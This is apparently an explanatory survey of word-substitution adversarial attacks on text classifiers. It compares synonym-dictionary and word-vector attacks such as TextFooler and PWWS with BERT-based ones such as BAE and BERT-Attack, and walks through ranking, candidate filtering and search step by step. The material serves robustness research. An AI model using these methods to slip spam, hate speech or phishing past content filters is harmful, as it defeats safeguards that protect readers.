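# Word substitution in adversarial text attacks: synonym dictionaries compared with language models

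## What a word-substitution attack does and what it must preserve

A word-substitution attack replaces a few words in a text so that an automatic classifier misclassifies it, while a human reader should notice no change in grammar or meaning. It is a type of adversarial attack, in which someone makes small changes to an input to cause a machine-learning model to err. Most early research on adversarial attacks concerned images, where a change in pixel values can be invisible. A changed word is always visible, so an attack on text must use words that readers will accept.

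Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) give an example in *TextAttack*, their paper on a software library that reimplements 16 published attacks. A sentiment classifier, which sorts reviews into positive and negative, labelled "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. When "spotless" replaced "perfect", it labelled the sentence negative with 100% confidence.

Researchers use word-substitution attacks to measure how robust a classifier is, and sometimes to produce extra training data for it. A spammer or propagandist could use them to get a message past an automatic filter, but the message still has to work on the people who read it. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) point out in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* that hate speech that no longer reads as hateful, or a phishing email in awkward English, has little effect on readers even if it gets past the filter.

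### The attacker and the target model

The target model is the classifier under attack. Most of the attacks compared here assume that the attacker can send it any text and read the probability it assigns to each class, but cannot see its parameters, training data or gradients (the derivatives that show how the output changes with each part of the input). *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020), which presents an attack that takes its replacements from a language model, calls this the soft-label black-box setting. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) makes the same assumption for TextFooler, an attack based on word vectors that later papers often use as their baseline.

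Attackers differ in how much they know about the target model. *LBA* (2026) deals with the hard-label case, in which the attacker sees only the predicted class and can make a fixed number of queries. The A2T attack, which Yoo and Qi (2021) designed for use in training in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, uses the model's gradients directly. What attackers know affects how they find the words worth changing, but they all need a source of replacement words.

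### Ranking the words

The common procedure is to rank the words by importance, build a set of candidate replacements, apply automatic tests to the results, and search until the classifier's label changes. A sentence from Garg and Ramakrishnan, "The restaurant service was poor", can illustrate these steps. Suppose a sentiment classifier correctly labels it negative, with a probability of 0.96. All the probabilities in this example are invented.

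The importance of a word is the fall in the correct label's probability when the attacker deletes that word:

I(w) = P(correct label | full text) − P(correct label | text without w)

| Deleted word | Text sent to the classifier | P(negative) | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | restaurant service was poor | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| restaurant | The service was poor | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| service | The restaurant was poor | 0.89 | 0.07 |
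| was | The restaurant service poor | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| poor | The restaurant service was | 0.41 | 0.55 |

The attack therefore starts with "poor" and changes "service" only if necessary. Published attacks vary the formula slightly. When deleting the word flips the label, TextFooler also adds the rise in the probability of the new label. Here the positive class rises from 0.04 to 0.59, which adds 0.55 and brings the score for "poor" to 1.10. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020), another attack that uses a language model, replaces the word with a mask token instead of deleting it. It also measures the fall in the logit, the raw score from which the classifier computes its probability. In theory, the mask has no influence of its own on the prediction, as *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) explains in its survey of attack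 components.

TextFooler then drops stop words such as "the" from the ranking, since replacing them tends to wreck the grammar.

### Building the candidate set

The candidate set is the list of words an attack considers as replacements for a given word. In static substitution, the list comes from a synonym dictionary or a table of word vectors and depends only on the word being replaced. In contextual substitution, a language model generates the candidates based on the surrounding sentence.

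A word vector is a list of numbers, usually a few hundred, that represents a word as a point in space. The training procedure places words near each other when they occur in similar contexts. To measure how near two words are, most attacks use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In an invented example, if "poor" had the vector (3, 4) and "broke" had (4, 3), their similarity would be 24/25, or 0.96. If "service" had the vector (−4, 3), its similarity to "poor" would be 0.

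Words that appear in similar contexts do not always have similar meanings. "Fast" and "slow", for example, turn up in much the same sentences. Attackers therefore usually use counter-fitted vectors, which are adjusted so that synonyms lie close together and antonyms far apart. But each word still has only one vector, so the neighbours of "poor" are the same whether it describes a family's income or a waiter's work. Garg and Ramakrishnan give "broke" as an example of a replacement that can result. They argue that a method that took the sentence into account could choose "terrible".

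A masked language model is trained to predict a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. BERT, which Google researchers released in 2018, is the best-known example. Given "The restaurant service was" followed by a blank, it assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary, and an attack can take the most probable entries as its candidate set. These words generally suit the grammar of the sentence but may not keep its meaning, since "excellent" fits this blank as well as "terrible" does.

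BERT has two roles in this literature, and one is as the target model. In many experiments, researchers attack a BERT that they have trained further to classify texts.

### Constraints and search

A constraint is an automatic test that a substitution must pass. Attacks commonly require the new word to be the same part of speech as the old one, and some set a minimum cosine similarity between the two word vectors. Many also compare the whole sentences. A sentence encoder, most often the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), turns each version into a vector, and the cosine similarity of the two vectors is the sentence-encoder similarity. Jin and colleagues write the conditions for a valid result as

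F(X′) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X′, X) ≥ ε

where F is the target model, X the original text, X′ the altered one, and ε the lowest similarity that the attacker will tolerate. Lowering ε admits more candidates, which makes success easier and the average result worse.

Passing such a test does not prove that an altered text still serves its original purpose. *WADBERT* (2026) describes a classifier that detects malicious web requests and tests its robustness against attacks including TextFooler, BERT-Attack and BAE. The texts altered by BERT-Attack had USE similarities of 0.92 and 0.97 on two datasets, but according to the paper, these scores do not guarantee that the altered requests are still valid web requests or still carry out the original attack.

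The last step is to search for a combination of replacements that works. A text with W words and T possible replacements for each has (T + 1)^W − 1 altered versions (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020, *Searching for a Search Method*). With 50 candidates per word, the five words of the restaurant sentence yield about 345 million. Instead of trying them all, attacks usually use a greedy search, which takes the words in order of importance and settles each before moving to the next.

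Suppose the candidates to replace "poor" are "terrible", "inferior" and "broke", all three pass the constraints, and they bring the probability of the negative class to 0.97, 0.47 and 0.38 respectively. "Terrible" is useless to the attacker because it raises the probability of the correct label. The other two words both flip the label. TextFooler and BAE would choose the one that keeps the text more similar to the original, as measured by a sentence encoder, and then stop. If no candidate had flipped the label, the attack would have kept the one that gave the lowest probability and moved on to "service". The attack fails if it runs out of words to replace. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts for which the attack finds a misclassified version.

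Yoo and colleagues compared search methods for attacking a BERT classifier of Yelp reviews, using candidates from counter-fitted vectors. Greedy search with ranking by deletion succeeded on 33.7% of the texts and needed 189 queries to the target model on average. Particle swarm optimisation, which evolves a population of altered texts, reached 47.2% but needed 20,279 queries. Replacing words in random order gave 29.9%. On this dataset, the importance ranking raised the success rate by only about four percentage points, although the gain was close to 20 points when the candidates came from HowNet, a database of word meanings.

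### What a substitution must preserve

Jin and colleagues ask that people classify the altered text the same way as the original, that it keep the original's meaning, and that it look natural and grammatical. Other papers list similar requirements under different names. Dyrmishi and colleagues, for example, call the first one, label preservation, "validity". It helps to separate four qualities, because a text can lose any one of them and keep the rest. The sentences in the table are altered versions of "The restaurant service was poor".

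| Quality | Definition | A sentence that lacks only this quality |
|---|---|---|
| Grammaticality | The text obeys the rules of grammar | The restaurant service were poor |
| Meaning preservation | The text says what the original said | The restaurant food was poor |
| Label preservation | A human would still put the text in the original class | The restaurant service was lousy (if the classes are formal and colloquial English) |
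| Naturalness | A reader takes the text for unaltered human writing | The eating-house service was poor |

The first sentence has an agreement error, but people make such mistakes and its message is intact. The fair measure of grammaticality is therefore the number of errors the attack adds. Dyrmishi and colleagues count those separately from the errors present in the text, because the original may already have had some.

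"The restaurant food was poor" is still a negative review, so a sentiment classifier that called it positive would be wrong. A test that checks only whether the correct label is preserved will accept this substitution, even though the complaint has changed. Substitutions that keep the meaning but change the correct label are rarer, and occur only in tasks where the class depends on something other than the message. For example, "lousy" describes much the same fault as "poor" in a lower register, so swapping them could change the label only if the task were to classify register. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) give a similar example in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, where changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning of a passage but can change its class from Modern to Early Modern English. In sentiment analysis, which many experiments on these attacks use,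 a change in the correct label nearly always means that the meaning has changed too.

The same paper sorts the requirements for an altered text into four categories, which much of the later work adopted. It gives examples based on Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?". Changing "a summer's day" to "a winter's day" violates semantics, and "Shall I compares thee" violates grammaticality. "Am I gonna compare thee" violates non-suspicion, the counterpart of naturalness, because it puts a modern colloquialism beside "thee". The fourth category, overlap, limits how much the two texts may differ as strings of characters. It matters most for attacks that misspell words. For word substitution, the corresponding measure is the percentage of words replaced. Label preservation is not a separate category, since the semantics requirement is there largely to ensure it.

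The attacker's purpose determines which of these demands apply. Someone trying to get a plagiarised paper past a checker needs correct grammar. But people who download an illegally shared document may know that the uploader has altered it and not care, as long as its meaning is unchanged.

### Dictionary or sentence

A fair comparison of dictionaries with language models, which choose candidate words based on the sentence, would keep the rest of the attack the same. Published success rates seldom isolate the effect of the candidate source, because new attacks tend to change several components at once. In the Yelp experiment of Yoo and colleagues, the same greedy search succeeded on 33.7% of texts with counter-fitted vectors, 54.3% with the WordNet dictionary and 91.9% with HowNet. All three sources are static, meaning that their candidates for a word don't depend on the sentence. Their constraints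 also differed. The counter-fitted candidates had to pass an additional test of word-vector similarity, which accounts for an unknown part of the gap.

TextFooler and BAE can be compared more fairly because both use greedy search, rank words by deletion, and check part of speech and USE similarity, though TextFooler also limits the distance between word vectors. In Yoo and Qi's stricter comparison, the A2T attack takes candidates from counter-fitted vectors and its variant A2T-MLM takes them from BERT, with the same ranking method and constraints. They expected counter-fitted vectors to tend to propose synonyms that may not suit the sentence, and BERT to propose words that suit the sentence but may change its meaning.

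Most of the relevant measurements date from 2019 to 2023 and concern the classifiers of those years, especially BERT. Attack designers have not converged on contextual substitution since then. *PivotAttack* (2026), a hard-label attack, still takes each word's nearest neighbours among the counter-fitted vectors. *HQA-VLAttack* (2026), which targets models that process images and text together, does the same, on the grounds that a masked language model's predictions rest on context alone and can be inconsistent with the original meaning. It uses BERT-Attack's method only for words that have no counter-fitted vector.

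## Replacements from synonym dictionaries and word-vector tables

In static substitution, an attacker can compute each word's candidate set in advance and look it up whenever the word occurs. Wang and Wang (2020), in *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding*, write Sᵢ for the candidate set of wᵢ, the i-th word of a text x. With a static source, Sᵢ = S(wᵢ), because the set depends only on the word itself.

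Published attacks often take replacement words from three static sources: the WordNet dictionary, the HowNet database and tables of counter-fitted vectors. *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (2021) points out that an attacker can choose any of these sources independently of the search method.

### WordNet synonym sets

WordNet is a Princeton University database that groups English words into sets of synonyms. Each set represents one meaning, so a word with several meanings belongs to several sets. The best-known attack that uses WordNet is PWWS, which Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*.

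For each word in the text, PWWS tries the WordNet synonyms and keeps the one that most reduces the probability of the correct label. It then ranks the words by a score that combines this reduction with the word's saliency (its contribution to the prediction), and replaces them in that order until the predicted label changes. TextFooler ranks the words before it tests any replacements.

If a word has k senses s₁, …, sₖ, PWWS pools the synonyms of all of them:

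S(w) = Syn(s₁) ∪ Syn(s₂) ∪ … ∪ Syn(sₖ)

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, give the example of a film review that contains the sentence "I highly recommend it". Here "recommend" means to express a good opinion of something, and WordNet gives "commend" as a synonym. For another sense, to push for something, it gives "urge" and "advocate". All three words enter the candidate set, although "I highly urge it" is nonsensical. WordNet contains the information needed to tell the senses apart, but the attack doesn't use it. Chiang and Lee advise identifying the sense first and using only its synonyms, which would leave "commend" as the only candidate here.

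PWWS also has few safeguards against bad replacements. Chiang and Lee list no constraints on meaning or grammar for it. The version in the TextAttack library only prevents the attack from changing the same word twice or replacing stop words.

Chiramal and Soh (2025), in *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI*, still take replacement words from WordNet. They use LIME, a tool that estimates how much each word contributed to a prediction, to choose which words to replace. They tested the method on 12 versions of the text "possibility of bankruptcy. lack of assurance. Poor stability.", each with one synonym swap. They report that 91% of these versions misled a BERT sentiment classifier, but only 8.3% misled RoBERTa, a related model, and none misled DistilBERT, a smaller one.

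Replacing "poor" with "inadequate" in "poor stability" keeps the meaning, and BERT labelled the result positive with 80.1% confidence. Replacing it with "hapless" raised the confidence to 89.7%, but "hapless" is a synonym of "poor" only in the sense of deserving pity. These results come from a single text, so they are weak evidence of the attack's strength.

### HowNet sememes

A sememe is a minimal unit of meaning, and linguists can describe a word's meaning as a combination of sememes. HowNet labels more than 100,000 English and Chinese words with about 2,000 sememes, labeling each sense separately. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) uses these labels to find replacements. One word can replace another if a sense of one has the same sememes as a sense of the other.

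HowNet therefore yields words with matching descriptions, which are not necessarily synonyms. For example, if "fish" were the only sememe for both "trout" and "salmon", the attack could swap them and make a restaurant review describe a different dish. Such matches are likely to be common because HowNet has so few labels for so many words. This may partly explain why greedy search succeeded far more often with HowNet than with WordNet in Yoo and colleagues' Yelp experiment.

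HowNet lists each sense of a word separately, but the attack accepts substitutes that match any of those senses, so the candidate set can still include words that don't fit the sense used in the sentence.

### Neighbours in a table of word vectors

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) takes candidates from a counter-fitted version of GloVe, a widely used table of word vectors. The attack is a genetic algorithm that keeps a population of altered texts, combines the most successful ones and makes further random changes. To change a text, it picks a word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours, and finds that word's nearest neighbours in the table. A language model then removes the neighbours that do not fit the surrounding words. The version that Morris and colleagues include in TextAttack takes eight neighbours per word, keeps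 60 texts in the population, runs for up to 20 rounds and changes at most 20% of the words.

Counter-fitting does not remove every antonym. Ivgi and Berant (2021), in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, implemented TextFooler's candidate sets and filters and published some of the altered texts that they found unacceptable. In one film review, "unconvincing" had replaced "compelling", and in another, "sensible" had replaced "unwise".

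Vector tables are also still used. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, 2026) presents a genetic algorithm that takes its replacements from GloVe. In the best case, it reduced a classifier's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, compared with 27.6% for BAE, which uses a language model. These figures measure how often the attacks mislead the classifier, not whether the replacements fit their sentences.

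### TextFooler's candidate step

Jin and colleagues start with the 50 nearest neighbours of a word among the counter-fitted vectors and discard any whose cosine similarity to the word is below a threshold δ. They chose these vectors for their strong results on SimLex-999, a test of how well a model measures the similarity of word pairs. They then use a part-of-speech tagger to remove candidates of a different word class. Each remaining candidate must also pass the USE sentence-similarity test with threshold ε.

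Jin and colleagues give δ as 0.7, but Morris, Lifland and colleagues report 0.5 in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, and Chiang and Lee also list 0.5. A minimum cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees between the two vectors, while 0.5 allows up to 60 degrees. Chiang and Lee also report that the sentence encoder compares only a 15-word window around the swap, with a threshold of 0.878, and that the word-class filter allows nouns and verbs to replace each other.

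The table below applies these steps to four possible neighbours of "poor" in "The restaurant service was poor". All the similarity scores are invented.

| Neighbour | Cosine similarity to "poor" | Word class | Sentence similarity | Survives if δ = 0.7 | Survives if δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| impoverished | 0.84 | adjective | 0.85 | no | no |
| poverty | 0.76 | noun | 0.80 | no | no |
| broke | 0.72 | adjective | 0.89 | yes | yes |
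| inferior | 0.61 | adjective | 0.93 | no | yes |

A stricter threshold can remove the better candidate. Here, the stricter threshold leaves only "broke", while the looser one also allows "inferior", which suits the sentence better. If both words changed the label, TextFooler would select "inferior" because of its higher sentence similarity.

Jin and colleagues tested the sentence-similarity check by running the attack on BERT without it. On MR, a dataset of one-sentence film reviews, removing the check lowered accuracy under attack from 11.5% to 6.2% and average similarity to the original texts from 0.65 to 0.58. In a comment on animated faces, the attack replaced "expressive" with "diction" when the check was off and with "affective" when it was on. "Affective" is an adjective, like the original word, but it still doesn't describe a face well.

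The complete TextFooler attack reduced BERT's accuracy from 97.0% to 6.6% on Yelp reviews by changing 13.9% of the words. On AG News, a set of short news items sorted by topic, it reduced accuracy from 94.2% to 12.5% by changing 22.0% of the words. Jin and colleagues also compared TextFooler with the genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues by attacking an LSTM, an older type of neural network, on IMDB film reviews. TextFooler succeeded on 99.7% of the texts and changed 5.1% of the words, while the genetic algorithm succeeded on 97.0% and changed 14.7%. Both attacks use counter-fitted vectors, so TextFooler's smaller number of changes must come from differences in search and settings.

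### Why the replacements do not fit the sentence

A table of word vectors has only one entry per word, so it doesn't separate the word's senses. WordNet and HowNet do, although the attack then merges them. Chiang and Lee listed the 30 nearest neighbours of several words from the headline "Second Private Team Sets Launch Date for Human Spaceflight", and most are not synonyms of the original word in any sense. The neighbours of "sets" include "establishes" and "defines", but also "betting", "gambling" and "toys". The neighbours of "private" include "confidential", "undercover" and "soldier".

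Because "private" is an adjective in this headline, the word-class filter can remove the noun "soldier" but not the adjective "undercover". TextFooler's altered headline begins "Second Privy Remit Set Lanza Timeline".

Among the candidates that pass the filters, the search tends to favour poor synonyms, because it selects words that change the classifier's prediction. A good synonym often leaves the prediction much as it was, as "terrible" did in the restaurant example. Many of the words that do change the prediction also read differently to people.

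The resulting errors take several forms. The table gives an example of each from the published output of static attacks.

| Error | Original | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong sense | a scientist who analyzed his blood | a scientist who analyzed his lineage |
| Wrong word class | A man with headphones is biking | A man with headphones is motorcycle |
| Wrong inflection | their computer animated faces are | their computer animated face are |
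| Wrong collocation | Poor stability | short stability |
| Wrong register | lack of assurance | want of sureness |
| Rare or misspelled word | rent this movie and enjoy | rent this movie and iike |

Some replacements are synonyms of the original word, but not in the sense the sentence uses. One example is the change from "poor" to "broke" in a comment on restaurant service. In another, from Jin and colleagues, TextFooler replaced "shows" with "testify" in "One man shows the ransom money to the other". "Testify" can replace "show" when evidence shows that something happened, but not when a man shows someone money. A wrong sense can also reverse a judgement. In PWWS output that Chiramal and Soh reproduce, a film director's "tremendous skill" became "terrible skill". Both adjectives can mean "very great", but most readers would take "terrible" as criticism, and on that reading a classifier that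 changes its label from positive to negative has not made a mistake.

Some replacements belong to the wrong word class because many English words can be both nouns and verbs. Jin and colleagues explain the replacement of "biking" with "motorcycle" this way, and the rule that lets nouns replace verbs makes such errors easier to make. Attacks without a word-class filter make cruder errors. In a headline about a company that wins a grant to study peptides, TextAttack's version of PWWS replaced the verb "study" with "bailiwick". The two words are synonyms only when "study" is a noun meaning a field of knowledge.

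**Wrong inflection.** A vector table has separate entries for "appreciate", "appreciates" and "appreciated", which lie close together because they mean nearly the same thing. A filter that checks only whether both words are verbs will accept any of them. In one text that Ivgi and Berant published, genius is "very virtually appreciates by contemporaries", where the original had "rarely appreciated". Swapping inflections changes the meaning little but usually breaks the grammar.

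**Wrong collocation or register.** A replacement can have the right sense and still sound wrong, because people habitually use certain words together. WordNet lists "short" and "inadequate" as synonyms of "poor" in the sense of not meeting a need, but "short" can describe money and not stability. Replacements can also break fixed phrases and names. TextFooler changed "melrose place", the name of a television series, to "melrose spot", and Ivgi and Berant found "adjourned of disbelief" in place of "suspension of disbelief". Other replacements have the wrong register, or tone. "Want of sureness" is grammatical and means roughly the same as "lack of assurance", but few people would write it in a modern business report.

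**Rare words.** Lists of synonyms or neighbours include words regardless of how common they are. Classifiers learn less about words that rarely occur in their training data, so a rare synonym may be enough to change the prediction. In *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) used the difference in frequency between replaced words and their substitutes to detect attacks. Vector tables can also contain misspellings, so some synonym swaps are effectively spelling attacks. Ivgi and Berant's examples include "iike" for "enjoy" and "fiirst" for "prime".

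A single swap can have several of these faults. In "One man testify the ransom money", "testify" has the wrong sense and the wrong ending. Jin and colleagues also describe task-sensitive content shift, an error that occurs even when the new word fits the sentence. In textual entailment, a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another. "A kid is running" follows from "a kid with red hat is running", but replacing "kid" with "girl" in the first sentence changes the correct answer, since the kid may be a boy.

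### Counting the wrong senses

Chiang and Lee measured how often PWWS chooses a synonym for the wrong sense. They used a public collection of altered texts that other researchers had made by attacking a BERT classifier of AG News with TextAttack. The attack succeeded on 57.25% of the texts it tried, which gave 4,140 altered news items with 26,600 replaced words.

For each replaced word, Chiang and Lee used software to determine its sense in the original sentence. They then made three lists, containing other forms of the word (such as "recommends" and "recommendation" for "recommend"), its WordNet synonyms in that sense, and its WordNet synonyms in all other senses. They removed duplicates so that a synonym in both the original sense and another sense counted as a match. They then checked which list contained the replacement.

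An appendix to their paper breaks down the same 26,600 words again, adding a category for replacements that appear on none of the lists.

| Replacement | Main analysis | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym in the sense in use | 5,398 (20.2%) | 4,319 (16.2%) |
| Synonym in another sense | 20,055 (75.4%) | 19,467 (73.2%) |
| Another form of the same word | about 3.8% | 1,026 (3.9%) |
| None of these | no figure | 1,788 (6.7%) |

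By either count, at most about a fifth of the replacements were synonyms in the relevant sense. This is hard to reconcile with Ren and colleagues' claim that PWWS maintains semantic similarity well and that people rarely notice the changes.

The exact percentages depend on the software that identified the senses. Chiang and Lee used the disambiguation function in NLTK, a text-processing toolkit. It uses the Lesk algorithm, which picks the sense whose dictionary definition shares the most words with the sentence. This method is crude, especially for short news items, which may share only a word or two with any definition. If it picks the wrong sense, it can count a good synonym as a mismatch. It can also count a bad synonym as a match, but only if the replacement came from that wrong sense. Chiang and Lee did not correct their figures for these errors.

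WordNet's fine distinctions between senses add to the uncertainty. It separates "poor" meaning unsatisfactory from "poor" meaning insufficient, and lists "inadequate" as a synonym only for the second. If the software assigned the first sense to "poor" in "The restaurant service was poor", it would classify "inadequate" as a mismatch, although most readers would accept the change. Chiang and Lee treat all mismatched synonyms as invalid, which is probably too strict. But they acknowledge that a synonym in the right sense may not suit the sentence, as with "short stability".

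The results were similar for three other target models. Between 70.2% and 74.5% of the replacements were synonyms of the original word in a different sense, and between 15.7% and 16.8% were synonyms in the sense used in the text. This suggests that the pattern does not depend on BERT, but it does not show that the senses were identified correctly, because Chiang and Lee used the same method to identify them each time.

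They also printed the first and last altered texts in the collection, to avoid selecting unusually bad examples. The first headline was "Ky. Company Wins Grant to Study Peptides". PWWS changed it to "Ky. Company profits yield to bailiwick Peptides", and changed the article "A" in the next sentence to "amp", short for ampere. In the last text, "Around the world" became "Around the cosmos", and the scientist examined a politician's "lineage" instead of his blood. These replacements clearly come from the wrong senses of the original words.

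### Checking the finished sentence with a language model

An attacker who gets candidate words from a static source can still use the sentence to choose among them. Alzantot and colleagues' attack does this with a language model trained on a billion words. When Mozes and colleagues reimplemented the attack, they used GPT-2, a later language model, to make it faster.

This check can reject a bad candidate but cannot supply a good one. Suppose the table of vectors offers "broke", "needy" and "impoverished" for "The restaurant service was poor". A language model may give all three a low score. It may also assign a high probability to "terrible" in the same position, but that makes no difference, because "terrible" is not on the list. If Φ(w, x) is the set of candidates that pass the check for word w in text x, then

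Φ(w, x) ⊆ S(w)

The sentence affects which candidates remain, but every one of them comes from a list compiled without it.

TextAttack's version of the Alzantot attack keeps the four candidates with the best language-model scores at each position. This rule only compares candidates with each other, so the best four can pass even if all eight neighbours suit the sentence badly. A fixed limit on the score avoids this problem but may leave no candidates.

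Ivgi and Berant used such a limit. They started with the synonym dictionary of Alzantot and colleagues and rejected any swap that raised the text's perplexity by more than 25%. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model, here GPT-2, predicts a text, so awkward wording usually raises it. A swap also had to keep the same part of speech and reach a USE similarity of at least 0.7.

Sentences in SST-2, a dataset of short film reviews, averaged 8.9 words, of which only 2.7 had any acceptable replacement, with an average of 2.4 synonyms each. Because Ivgi and Berant also limited the attack to about a tenth of the words, it had roughly 28 altered versions of a sentence to choose from. IMDB reviews averaged 242 words, of which 97 were replaceable, with 3.6 synonyms each. The choice for each word was almost as narrow, but there were about 2 × 10⁶⁴ possible combinations. Strict filtering therefore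 restricts an attacker much more on a single sentence than on a long review, where the attack can skip words without a suitable synonym and change others.

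## Replacements generated from the sentence by a language model

A synonym dictionary or vector table proposes replacements from the word alone. A masked language model can do the reverse. If the attacker hides the word, the model proposes replacements from the rest of the sentence alone. For every entry v in its vocabulary V, it computes a score z_v from the words on both sides of the gap, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

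P(wᵢ = v | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁, wᵢ₊₁, …, wₙ) = exp(z_v) / Σ exp(z_u), where the sum runs over all entries u in V

The K vocabulary entries with the highest probabilities form the candidate set. The model's input excludes the hidden word wᵢ, so "The restaurant service was poor" and "The restaurant service was excellent" produce the same candidates for their last word.

The predictions tend to suit the sentence because the model learns by filling gaps in a very large amount of ordinary text, and training adjusts its parameters to raise the probability of the word that the writer used. Writers seldom put a bare singular noun after "A man with headphones is", so the model should give "motorcycle" a low probability there. The plural verb in "their computer animated ___ are" makes "faces" more likely than "face", and "of disbelief" makes "suspension" more likely than "adjourned". Static attacks produced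 the less suitable word in all three cases. The model's probability for a word reflects word class, inflection and collocation together, whereas an attacker who uses a dictionary needs a separate check for each.

Rare words seldom appear among the top predictions for a similar reason. They are hardly ever the right answer in training, so the model gives them a low probability in most positions. Roth and colleagues count this as an advantage, since rare words tend to make readers suspicious. Many rare words also lack their own entry in the model's vocabulary. BERT's has 30,522 entries, some of which are pieces of words.

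These tendencies weaken further down the list. If K is 50, the candidate set contains 50 words even if only three or four sound right in the sentence.

### BAE

BAE ranks the words by deletion and works through them in order of importance. Garg and Ramakrishnan describe these steps for each word:

1. BAE replaces the word with a mask and takes BERT's 50 most probable predictions.
2. It removes stop words and any prediction of a different word class from the original. In sentiment tasks, it also uses counter-fitted vectors to remove antonyms.
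3. It removes any candidate that brings the USE similarity between the altered text and the original below 0.8.
4. It tests the remaining candidates on the target model and chooses among them by the same rule as TextFooler: the most similar text if any candidate flips the label, and otherwise the swap that most reduces the probability of the correct label.

The table follows six possible predictions for the last word of "The restaurant service was poor", using invented numbers.

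| Prediction | Probability from BERT | Sentence similarity | Result of the filters | P(negative) after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| excellent | 0.12 | 0.86 | removed as an antonym | not tested |
| suspended | 0.04 | 0.84 | removed as a verb | not tested |
| slow | 0.03 | 0.88 | kept | 0.93 |
| terrible | 0.02 | 0.95 | kept | 0.97 |
| free | 0.01 | 0.78 | removed for low similarity | not tested |
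| average | 0.01 | 0.90 | kept | 0.44 |

Only "average" flips the label, so BAE would return "The restaurant service was average". The sentence is natural English, although it is a milder complaint than the original. BERT's probabilities determine which words enter the list but don't affect which one BAE chooses, so BAE can choose the fiftieth-ranked candidate if it has the right effect on the target model.

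To replace a second word, BAE masks it in the already altered text. If the first swap turned "rooms" into "room", BERT bases its next prediction on text containing the singular. This helps the replacements agree with each other, but BERT has to process the text again for each word BAE tries to replace.

The similarity check differs between versions of the attack. According to Chiang and Lee, the version in TextAttack requires a similarity of 0.936 and compares the text with what it was before the latest swap. Each swap can then pass the check while the text becomes less and less similar to the original.

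### Inserting words

A masked language model can also predict a word where the original text had none, which a synonym dictionary cannot do. BAE has four modes. BAE-R only replaces words. BAE-I inserts a new word to the left or right of an important one. BAE-R/I does one or the other at each important word, and BAE-R+I replaces the word and then inserts another beside it.

Garg and Ramakrishnan show how each mode, and TextFooler, altered a positive comment on a film. A BERT classifier labeled every altered version in the table negative.

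| Attack | Text | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| None (original) | This film offers many delights and surprises. | no changes |
| TextFooler | This flick citations disparate revel and surprises. | four words replaced |
| BAE-R | This movie offers enough delights and surprises | two words replaced |
| BAE-I | This lovely film platform offers many pleasant delights and surprises | three words inserted |
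| BAE-R/I | This lovely film serves several pleasure and surprises. | three words replaced, one inserted |
| BAE-R+I | This beautiful movie offers many pleasant delights and surprises. | one word replaced, two inserted |

TextFooler left the sentence without a verb, because "citations" is a noun. BAE-R kept the sentence grammatical, though "enough delights" is fainter praise than "many delights". The inserted words "lovely", "beautiful" and "pleasant" make the comment more favourable, so a reader would have even less reason to call it negative.

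BAE's output contains errors. "Several pleasure" lacks a plural, so a word from the top 50 can still break agreement. The word-class filter misses this error if it treats singular and plural nouns alike. "Film platform" is grammatical but turns a film into something like a streaming service. The filter applies only to replacements, because an inserted word has no original word to compare its class with.

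Garg and Ramakrishnan measured how much insertion adds by counting the texts that BAE-R/I could successfully attack and a simpler mode could not. With a BERT classifier of MR film reviews, 24.3% of the test sentences could be attacked by BAE-R/I but not by replacement alone, 12.9% by BAE-R/I but not by insertion alone, and 5.7% by BAE-R/I but not by either simpler mode. Insertion thus made more sentences vulnerable than replacement did. Because this gain comes from adding words, success rates for BAE-I, BAE-R/I and BAE-R+I do not measure how well a language model finds substitutes. Only BAE-R can be compared with TextFooler on that point.

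### Leaving the original word visible

BERT-Attack also takes its candidates from BERT but does not mask the word it wants to replace. Li, Ma and colleagues explain why with the sentence "I like the cat". If the attacker hides "cat", then "dog" fits the gap just as well, and nothing in the input favours a word with a similar meaning. If "cat" stays in place, the scores at that position depend on the word as well as on its surroundings:

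P(v at position i | w₁, …, wᵢ, …, wₙ)

BERT can suggest replacements for a word even when it sees that word, because its training discourages copying the input. Of the words BERT has to predict, training leaves one in ten unchanged and replaces another one in ten with a random word, so copying would often give the wrong answer. The original word usually gets a high probability, but other words that suit both the sentence and the original word also rank well.

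Later papers sometimes swap the descriptions of the two attacks. Chiang and Lee write that BERT-Attack masks the word and BAE leaves it visible, but the papers that introduced the attacks describe the reverse.

Chiang and Lee ran BERT both ways themselves, so their comparison of the two methods does not depend on those names. They took the words that TextFooler had replaced in AG News items, generated 30 candidates for each, and counted how many were WordNet synonyms or other forms of the original word. The table gives the averages.

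| Source of the 30 candidates | Synonyms in the sense in use | Synonyms in another sense | Other forms of the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 1.19 |
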